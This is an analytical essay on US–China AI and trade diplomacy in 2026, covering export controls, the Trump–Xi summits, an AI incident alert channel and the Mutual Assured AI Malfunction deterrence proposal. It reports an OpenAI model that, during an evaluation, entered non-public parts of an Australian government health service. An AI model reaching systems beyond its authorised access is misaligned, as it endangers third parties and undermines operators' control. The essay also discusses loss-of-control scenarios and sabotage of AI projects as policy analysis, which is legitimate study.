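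The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. The day before, Beijing extended its side by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). It will keep an additional 24 percent tariff on American goods suspended until 10 January 2027 and continue to charge 10 percent (Yicai Global, *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months*, 2026). The pause on the rare-earth rules runs for the same two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). In return, Washington kept suspended its blacklist extension and its measures against Chinese shipping (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). It also renewed 178 tariff exemptions, but Bessent, the treasury secretary, said further progress would depend on concrete results (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends China Tariff Exclusions as Bessent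 Seeks Busan Results*, 2026).

Each government has stopped some of the actions that hurt the other most, but can resume them at short notice. Zartman calls this kind of arrangement an agreeing formula.

### Whether either side thought it was stuck

Officials on both sides came close to saying that they could not win by raising tariffs further. In April 2025 Bessent told investors that nobody thought rates of 145 and 125 percent could last. China's tariff commission said that American goods could no longer sell in China at those tariff rates, so it would ignore any further American increases.

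In August 2025 Trump claimed that the United States had "much bigger and better cards" and could "destroy" China by playing them. Several contributors to a ChinaFile discussion the following month thought that China was winning. One wrote that Chinese leaders had convinced Washington that they had all the leverage by cutting off supplies of magnets, although they did not. Another thought Beijing had become more confident since April that it could absorb economic pressure and extract concessions. A third called the negotiations an "unstable stalemate". If most of the contributors were right, China at that point expected to gain from more pressure and was not in a stalemate.

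Policy reversals are better evidence of leverage than claims about who has it. The American government banned the H20 in April and allowed its sale again that summer. A contributor to ChinaFile argued that fear of losing rare-earth licences was making the administration reluctant to expand its chip controls, and that officials did not like to admit how badly the licensing system affected defence manufacturers. Tang (2026) reports some support for this in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. In November 2026, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Trump was explaining away an embarrassing delay, so the remark may have been a convenient excuse, but it would be an odd one for a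 president who thought he could escalate without consequences.

China also retreated when it suspended rules it had announced three weeks earlier. But the suspension is weaker evidence that Beijing felt stuck, because China received American concessions in exchange and may simply have used a threat successfully.

### Chips that China may buy but rarely orders

The United States has since both loosened and tightened its position on chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened a way for China to buy the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip than the H20. The department now reviews applications case by case, after previously refusing almost all of them, and the US government takes a 25 percent cut (Loveless, 2026, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*). The rule caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold to American users (Federal Register,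 2026). An outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

Few Chinese companies have taken up the offer. Bessent said on 20 November that he had seen a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips and the equipment around them. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in that effort (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence.

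The lack of orders has several possible explanations. Chinese companies may already have enough good chips, though if Bessent is right about the gap, those training the largest models probably do not. Companies may prefer to rent better chips in other countries, which the American rules did not clearly prevent. Or the government may be discouraging purchases. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, even though Washington had just relaxed its ban. If the government is behind the lack of orders, Beijing is accepting a disadvantage now so that Chinese chipmakers have customers, and pressure from Washington would only strengthen its commitment to that policy.

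### New controls on both sides

On 16 October 2026, during the truce, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and 17 in solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would need licences. The ban would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data and of AI agents that serve national defence. Companies would need a licence to export designs for AI chips with stacked components.

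The draft's licence requirement depends on whether restricted technology leaves China, physically or digitally. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad. It would not need one to let foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that developers have already published is exempt. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately.

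China's commerce ministry said the list was meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups from obtaining AI that writes and alters malicious software, Xinhua reports. Many Americans would share that aim. The ministry also said that the list targeted no particular country, and it called for talks with other countries on the spread of dangerous AI and the loss of human control over it. China also seems to have commercial motives. Cui Fan, a trade professor, told Global Times that such lists prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology while they restrict China's own research. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that Washington might retaliate.

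Five days later, China protested an American order requiring civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The commerce ministry demanded that Washington withdraw the order, but also urged the Americans to make good use of the new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The United States issued new limits of its own on 16 November, a week after the truce was extended and on the day Trump left to meet Xi in Asia. Earlier rules had focused on who received a chip. Since 2023 American companies had needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department restated this requirement in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). But a Chinese developer could rent time on chips that someone else owned in Malaysia, and Megaspeed supplied computing to Chinese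 companies this way.

The new rule is meant to close that route. Foreign data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must identify who is using their chips. Exporters also need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Lutnick judged that buyers there were more likely than usual to pass chips on. The Commerce Department skipped the usual public consultation and gave companies with sales under way 90 days to obtain licences (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

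A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two countries' understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The presidents still met three days after the announcement and were friendly in public. Apparently each government now expects the other to tighten its AI controls during a trade truce, and neither has treated such tightening as enough reason to end the truce.

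### Why the truce stopped at trade

Tariffs and rare-earth licences are easy to suspend and reinstate. Manufacturers use up magnets and need more every month, so China keeps its leverage over them even after it resumes shipments. But a Chinese company that has received 10,000 chips can train models on them for years, whatever Washington decides later. An American government that trades chips for a Chinese promise therefore loses its leverage once the chips are delivered, before China has kept its promise.

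The two sides also disagree about what chips are for. In trade, both could gain by returning to something like the old arrangement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a framework to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks farm trade is fairly simple to advance compared with AI and chip controls. Easing the chip controls on China is a loss for the United States as long as American officials see them as protecting their lead. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

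Trump would also find it harder to commit his side on chips. He can suspend a tariff or delay a rule himself. But Tang reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and make allies match American restrictions. Beijing has to consider that Congress might undo whatever Trump agrees to.

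### Self-sufficiency as an escape

China and the United States both think they can relieve the pain on their own. China is developing its own chips, and the United States wants to get rare earths elsewhere. Each treats the pain as a reason to stop depending on the other, which would end the deadlock without negotiation.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a country loses 20 a year by depending on a rival. If it expects this to continue for ten years, it faces a loss of 200 and would concede a good deal to avoid it. If it expects to be self-sufficient in three years, it faces a loss of only 60 and will refuse any settlement that requires giving up more than that. Now suppose the rival tightens its controls, which raises the yearly loss to 25. The country responds by spending an extra 5 on its own industry and now expects to be self-sufficient in two years. Its total loss is then 2 × 25 +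 5 = 55, so the tighter controls have made it less willing to settle even though it loses more each year.

Self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing was already a national goal for China in 2020. China Focus argues that the Biden administration's chip controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that the country should not rely on any other power in sectors critical to its security. According to the essay, the choice to build a domestic industry was easy because the alternative was to accept American dominance indefinitely.

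Beijing can keep refusing a settlement as long as it believes it will catch up. If Bessent is right that China is many years behind, it may find that self-sufficiency takes longer and costs more than it hoped, and the stalemate could start to hurt again. The same could happen to the United States with rare earths, because, as the Cairo Review points out, Western countries would have to rebuild whole supply chains. The truce makes waiting easier for both sides. American manufacturers can buy Chinese magnets while their government looks for other suppliers, and Chinese companies can order H200s if domestic chips fall short.

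Self-sufficiency in chips does not protect a country from cyberattacks carried out with another country's AI, or from AI systems that escape their developers' control. Any case for cooperating on AI despite the chip fight has to start from these shared dangers.

### Whether AI could succeed where trade did not

Andrade makes that case in the China Focus essay, using three conditions for effective economic pressure that he borrows from the political scientist William Norris. The country applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. Andrade thinks American tariffs and controls met none of them. Companies rerouted their trade, so China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024 while total imports kept rising. And Washington's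 demand was in effect that China remain technologically inferior.

He expects AI safety to be easier for two reasons. Both countries would suffer from a catastrophic failure, so neither needs to force the other to care. Also, perhaps two dozen organisations do all the most advanced work, compared with some 50,000 exporters in the trade war. Governments could therefore reach them before commercial networks grow too complicated to control. He proposes a channel for reporting incidents, common tests for dangerous capabilities, and audits of the largest training runs.

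His third condition is the most useful part of the argument. Neither country has to fall behind or give up its chips or its controls to have an incident channel. The two governments agreed to set one up in September 2026, together with the dialogue on AI, while the chip restrictions stayed in force. This also counts against the claim in The Cairo Review that American controls would continue to prevent progress on an international safety regime, at least if such a modest step qualifies as progress.

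The argument about numbers is weaker. Andrade writes that model training has no dense network of export routes of the kind that formed around container shipping. The Megaspeed affair suggests that one was already forming in South-East Asia, and Washington has just written 132 pages of rules to deal with it. Andrade also says that no company can get around a technical standard. But unless someone can check, a company can decline to run the agreed tests, or run them on a different model from the one it uses.

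Audits of large training runs would reopen the dispute over chips, because an auditor has to know how much computing power a developer used and where it was located. If a Chinese company answered honestly, the United States might learn which of its export controls had failed, and the Commerce Department could then tighten them.

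## Three Trump–Xi summits in 2026 and the AI dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. After Shenzhen an American official said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government relaxed its controls on AI technology in return, and both announced new ones that autumn.

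These agreements may be a sign that the rivalry had started to ripen. But both governments could have feared the same accident while each still hoped to win. Trade negotiators who were already meeting may also have found AI a convenient subject to agree on.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The Trump administration showed little interest in talking to China about AI until spring 2026, when the American developer Anthropic revealed its Mythos model. Singer writes that Mythos and another American model, GPT-5.5, uncovered security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent, the treasury secretary, met leaders of the largest American banks to discuss their vulnerabilities, then advised his colleagues that the government should review new models before release. AI companies objected, and the White House assured them that any review would be voluntary, the Los Angeles Times reported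 in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

Officials told the newspaper that Mythos had alarmed both governments and that the two had quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's trip to Beijing. Jake Sullivan, who had failed to interest the incoming administration in continuing the 2024 dialogue, said its attitude had changed within a few weeks. On the Sunday before the summit, a senior official told reporters that Washington wanted a channel for AI like those it already had with China in other fields, but had not decided its form.

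The evidence of alarm in Beijing comes mostly from Americans. Sullivan said of the Chinese leaders that "their level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". He said some Chinese lab leaders thought they might never catch up because they had too little computing power. Such despair is less clearly a reason to negotiate than the alarm the officials described. A government that fears a dangerous model has a reason to talk to the country that built it, while fear of falling behind may just lead it to spend more on catching up.

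In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026), but they did not settle on a channel for AI talks. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by "strategic stability". Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. For AI, the main result seems to have been permission to continue discussions. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue, and on 21 July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning official talks.

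### From proposal to agreement in a week

On 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade negotiations, in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent used the meeting to propose a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*.

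Greer kept the controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, confirmed that the two sides had discussed AI, but Beijing did not say publicly whether it accepted the US proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

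Trump and Xi approved both the dialogue and the channel during the state visit that week. They also extended the trade truce, and their governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Each government then published its own account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American fact sheet, and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese version. The table adds what officials and state media on each side said about these subjects up to late November.

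| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |
| Topics for November | Testing models before release; keeping human judgment in command | No official list; an account linked to state television named risk grades, reporting rules and a voice for more countries |
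| After Shenzhen | Humans must take part in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control; no mention of military decisions |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government kept using "AI". The change probably only reflects Trump's taste, but it could give a government an excuse not to report an embarrassing accident. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and none of the recent incidents required one, so the government could argue that the term didn't cover the model involved.

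Beijing also gives the dialogue a smaller role in governing AI than the American announcement might suggest. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether talks between the two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He called the dialogue an integral part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The White House had used "fairness" and "reciprocity" in May, but not "respect". Beijing wants the United States to treat it as an equal, so holding the dialogue has some value for it even if the delegates agree on nothing.

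### An alert channel without a threshold

The two governments have agreed that there should be a direct channel. Bessent said each should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. They have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents count, or what the government that receives a warning should do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1963 hotline agreement was also short, but it set out what each side had to do.

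A recent accident shows why the threshold is hard to set. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to rely on the company to report the incident and then decide whether it was serious. Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one country could misread a technical failure as an attack.

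The lack of agreed criteria can also stop a government from sending a warning at all. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an American model breaks into a Chinese network by accident. If Washington stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing will find the intrusion and treat it as an attack, which would do the United States 500 units of harm, so the expected harm is 50. A warning that Beijing believes lowers the chance to 2 percent and the expected harm to 10, a reduction of 40. If admitting the accident does Washington 30 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets, it will send the warning. Now suppose the two governments have never agreed on what an accident looks like, and Beijing suspects a cover story. The warning then lowers the chance only to 6 percent and reduces the expected harm by 20, which is less than the harm of admitting the accident, so Washington stays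 silent.

Chinese negotiators seem to have seen this problem. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that they had run short of time in September and left the details for November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed what the two sides might discuss then. They would have to decide what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would also have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens when a government fails to report one. The last item implies some penalty for failing to report, which goes further than anything Bessent has described in public.

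It is doubtful whether the November round took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). By 17 November the governments had not announced a date. A week later, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as set for that month in a caption above Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. No report of a meeting seems to have appeared by 5 December. The governments may have held the round quietly, postponed it, or counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange. In any of these cases, the rules for the channel would remain unpublished.

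### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that he spoke of a dialogue the governments were still establishing.

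The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on chips. Xi called for more communication and coordination on the security risks of AI, and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the same account, Trump listed farm products, energy and super intelligence as fields for cooperation. He told NBC News that he and Xi both thought at least minimal guardrails would be a good thing. When asked what he meant by minimal, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026), which cites Reuters.

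The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement to CNBC. According to AsiaOne, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If Xi did agree to this, he went well beyond the 2024 Lima understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment would apply to an invasion, a blockade or a large cyberattack.

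The commitment has two weaknesses. First, Bessent described it in different ways within a single interview. He said humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, which would include the choice of a single target, but he also spoke only of launching major operations. Under the narrower wording, a general could order an air campaign and then let software choose and strike every target. Second, Xinhua's long account of the meeting did not mention any military commitment, whereas both governments published the point about nuclear weapons after Lima. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's claim, but Chinese officials often call for human control of AI in general. Until Beijing confirms the commitment or the two governments publish a text, the evidence for it is one American official's description of a conversation.

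### Whether either side thinks it is stuck

American officials still talk as though they expect to win. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, saying this would help China catch up. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win.

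The Chinese side is harder to judge. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for talks because it was losing ground, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They also expected American restrictions to speed up China's own industry. An official who believed this would expect to get better terms by waiting. But the commentators were writing partly to impress readers at home and abroad, and what Remler heard from Chinese technologists suggests otherwise.

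The two countries may be competing for different things. Scott Kennedy, also at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says Chinese leaders see several races, while American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. China has put more effort into spreading AI through factories and the rest of its economy. If he is right, each government could believe it is winning the race it cares about. Remler doubts that the difference is deliberate and thinks China has fallen behind.

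The American lead is short by published measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best model that anyone can download, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, which were American. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a larger gap in October for the hacking skills that made Mythos frightening. Both compared released models, so neither covers what laboratories in either country have not released. Bessent's remark that China is "probably many years behind" was about its chips, not its models.

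A lead of a few months may mean that neither country can pull far ahead of the other, particularly if Chinese companies can copy American models cheaply. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of doing this on an industrial scale, by training their own models on the outputs of American ones. But the value of a three-month lead depends on the speed of progress. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a country three months ahead is at 2^(3/12), or about 1.2 times, its rival's level. If capability doubles every two months, the same country is at 2^(3/2), or about 2.8 times, its rival's level. A leader who expects AI to speed up its own development will therefore value a small lead more as time passes, and has less reason to see the race as a stalemate.

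### Danger without deadlock

Competition in AI models does not yet hurt either government the way tariffs and magnet shortages hurt manufacturers in 2025. China lacks computing power, but it usually responds by building more of its own. For the United States, the pain is mostly fear of attacks on banks, hackers using Chinese models, and systems that act in ways their developers did not intend. Zartman would call this a precipice, which adds pressure to a stalemate but does not replace one.

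Both governments now acknowledge the danger. Singer points to Shanghai AI Lab, which built its own tests for extreme risks and got results that an Anthropic co-founder considered similar to his company's. China's commerce ministry cited malicious software when it proposed its own export controls in October. The US administration changed its policy when it began to consider reviewing models before release, despite objections from its industry allies. This change is better evidence of concern than a speech, although a voluntary review involves little sacrifice. There is no comparable evidence that either government recognises a deadlock.

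The two sides see a way to agree on warnings and human control. Chinese officials kept returning to export controls in Geneva in 2024, but in September 2026 Beijing accepted a channel even though Greer had excluded the controls from the talks. This is a real change, but it does not prove that Beijing now expects Washington to reciprocate concessions on AI, because China received other things that week, including a longer truce and progress on tariffs. No one has publicly offered a way out of the wider competition, and Ng reports that disputes over chips and export controls were still open after Shenzhen.

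Either president can order his officials to answer an alert. Making the alerts useful is harder for Trump, since private companies would usually be the first to know of an accident. Xi has more power over Chinese companies, but it is unclear which of his officials are in charge. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, the commerce ministry claimed responsibility for the session in New York, and the foreign ministry referred reporters elsewhere. On the American side, the dialogue has depended heavily on Bessent, whose department does not normally deal with AI safety or military command. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Officials with modest authority could probably manage these exchanges.

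### Why the talks began

The case for an early ripe moment rests mainly on the administration's change of mind and on the despair that Remler reported. Under Pruitt's readiness theory, which treats willingness to negotiate as a matter of degree, both governments could have become somewhat readier without being ready to settle. But in Zartman's version both must think they cannot win, and the American president has said nearly the opposite. Both governments also tightened their controls between the Washington summit and the Shenzhen meeting. Escalation alone does not rule out ripeness, since Cuba reinforced its army in Angola in the same year that it agreed to leave. But Cuba had also accepted in principle that all its troops would go home, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to give up anything comparable.

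Fear of a shared danger explains the subject and timing of the dialogue much better. American officials began to talk about a channel within weeks of seeing Mythos. They went on to discuss warnings, tests and human control with China, which concern accidents and misuse and would not stop either country from racing. Two governments can want such measures even if both are confident of winning, just as rival shipping companies can agree on distress signals. Fear explains the pace less well, because officials who feared an imminent catastrophe would hardly have taken four months to propose an alert system and then let two more pass without publishing a rule for using it.

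Trade diplomacy explains much of that. The treasury secretary and the trade representative made the proposal to China's chief trade negotiator, and Beijing filed the discussion under its trade mechanism. The presidents were due to meet four days later and had little else to announce on the issues that divide them. A channel without staff or thresholds suited both because they could present it as progress without having to change anything. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) does not mention AI, which suggests that even Bessent's speech in November was largely about trade.

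But trade diplomacy does not explain why the negotiators chose AI. Trump and Xi needed good news at least as much when they met in Busan in October 2025, and their truce did little about AI. The most obvious difference in 2026 was that the American government had seen what Mythos could do. Most likely, a shared danger put AI on the agenda, mainly at Washington's initiative, and the trade talks provided the officials, the date and perhaps China's reason for agreeing. There is little sign of a ripe moment in Zartman's sense. This conclusion is firmer for the United States than for China, whose leaders have said much less about their reasons.

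### What would tell these explanations apart

A breakdown in trade relations would be the clearest test of whether the AI dialogue depends on fear of the danger or on the trade bargain. Disputes over Taiwan have led China to break off other security talks before. If the truce collapsed and the AI officials kept meeting, fear of the danger would have to be a large part of the reason. If the dialogue stopped at once, it was probably part of the trade bargain, or Beijing was at least willing to treat it that way. The test is imperfect because a government can suspend talks it values to show anger.

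A warning that embarrassed the sender, such as an admission that one of its models had broken into the other country's computers, would also be informative, because a government that wanted only a summit announcement would have no reason to send it. Agreed thresholds, a staffed office and a joint exercise would be weaker evidence of the same kind, since they take effort and attract little praise. Continued silence about the November round would favour the trade explanation, although governments sometimes keep useful technical talks quiet.

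Evidence of a ripe moment would have to concern the competition itself. Officials might tell their own legislatures or party colleagues that a lasting lead was out of reach, or accept a limit that meant giving up part of their lead. The timing of offers could also help identify what prompted them. If the governments became more willing to negotiate as the gap between their models closed, deadlock would be the likelier cause. If new offers followed frightening models and accidents regardless of the gap, the likelier cause would be danger. If offers appeared only in the weeks before a summit or a tariff deadline, it would be reasonable to suspect the trade calendar. Memoirs and internal records may eventually settle some of these questions, though readers will need to treat them with the same caution as Crocker's account of Angola.

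The next summit is unlikely to show which explanation is right. Trump told Fox News that he expects Xi at the Group of 20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). Months earlier, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) cited sources who said the United States planned to use the event as a stage for the two presidents. They still have tariff cuts to finish and a truce that expires in January, and neither government has announced an AI agreement for the meeting. Extending the truce and saying something more about AI would fit a shared fear, a trade bargain or a slowly ripening rivalry about equally well. A joint text on military decisions would at least show whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described.

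## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal to stop either side from winning

American officials still expect to win the AI competition, and a government that expects to win is not in a stalemate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a way to remove that expectation. Each power would threaten to disable any attempt by the other to dominate the world through AI, so neither could hope to dominate alone. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without bringing on its own ruin. They do not use Zartman's terms, but they call the result they expect a "stalemate".

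### How the threat is meant to work

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A country that tried it could lose control of the result and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to the rest of the world. Its rivals would have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would sabotage the project rather than wait to see which happened. A government that expected this sabotage would have little reason to start the project.

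The sabotage would begin covertly, with spies reading a developer's internal messages. Hackers or insiders could then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that an expensive training run produced a disappointing model. If that was not enough, a government could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could protect a large project from all these attacks. Missiles can destroy a data centre above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

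"Superintelligence Strategy" presents its proposal as a description of deterrence, not a call for attacks. But it also advises governments to expand their ability to disrupt AI projects through cyberattacks, and suggests measuring progress by the number of unknown software flaws a state could use to disable a major project. To limit any clash, it recommends that each side make clear which actions it would take and in what order, and build its data centres far from cities.

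It is unclear whether this deterrent exists yet. Hendrycks and colleagues write in one place that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and in another that it may soon. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they expect it to become the default. The deterrent works only if both sides know about it, and American leaders do not talk as if they expect China to stop them. When Anthropic revealed Mythos in 2026, there was no public sign that Beijing threatened or attempted sabotage. This is weak evidence against the deterrent, since good sabotage stays secret and Mythos was not a bid for world domination. But a deadlock is not yet a stalemate in Zartman's sense if neither government acknowledges it.

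### Deadlock first, negotiation later

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a step towards negotiation, though a distant one. They have little faith in a voluntary halt to AI development, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt and neither side could check that the other had stopped. They expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. MAIM can begin without long negotiations because it requires only a shared understanding of the situation.

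*Superintelligence Strategy* does not propose a stand-off that lasts for decades, however. A government that wanted to build more capable AI would have a reason to let inspectors in, because they could show that its project did not deserve to be sabotaged. Its rival could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Later the two might install jointly controlled off-switches. They might proceed with a slow intelligence recursion under international supervision in a period of growth and better relations, after negotiating how to share the benefits. The paper gives this last stage only a few lines and does not explain who would supervise it or how the parties would divide the gains.

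Under MAIM, the two governments would also need some agreement to secure the deadlock that is supposed to make them willing to agree. To keep data centres vulnerable, Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that neither side will fortify them, and cite the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as a model. But Washington and Moscow signed that treaty after reaching nuclear parity, when each already knew that it could not win.

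A mutually hurting stalemate also requires pain, not just deadlock. Under MAIM, both countries could go on selling AI services, building chips and equipping their armies with drones, and would give up only the hope of superintelligence. Leaders might find that comfortable, which would make it what Zartman calls a soft, self-serving stalemate. Some pain would come from the fear that an attack could ruin a very large investment. Otherwise, the proposal relies on the benefits of supervised development to attract both countries. This is a mutually enticing opportunity, and Zartman found few cases in which one was enough to open talks.

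MAIM could also weaken the sense of a way out. In the Bosnian war an outsider applied the force, but under MAIM each party would use force against the other and then need the other to trust its offer of a settlement. A government that has just found a rival's agents inside its laboratories is unlikely to expect that rival to reciprocate concessions.

### Whether a threat of sabotage would convince anyone

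For MAIM to work, each side must be able to tell when the other is making a bid for dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how a government could miss an important advance until it was too late, or mistake ordinary activity for a threat and attack. According to *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, people will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight.

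Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on and that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the office messaging service Slack would be enough. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, so that human inspectors would not see its secrets. They admit that this is speculative. Each government would also have to trust the inspecting system, and a state with something to hide would have reason to tamper with it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which no one knows how close anyone is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that a faster and more open race might be safer. If she is right, a stand-off that postponed the technology could prolong that period. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks that speed itself is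 the danger because competitors cut corners on safety.

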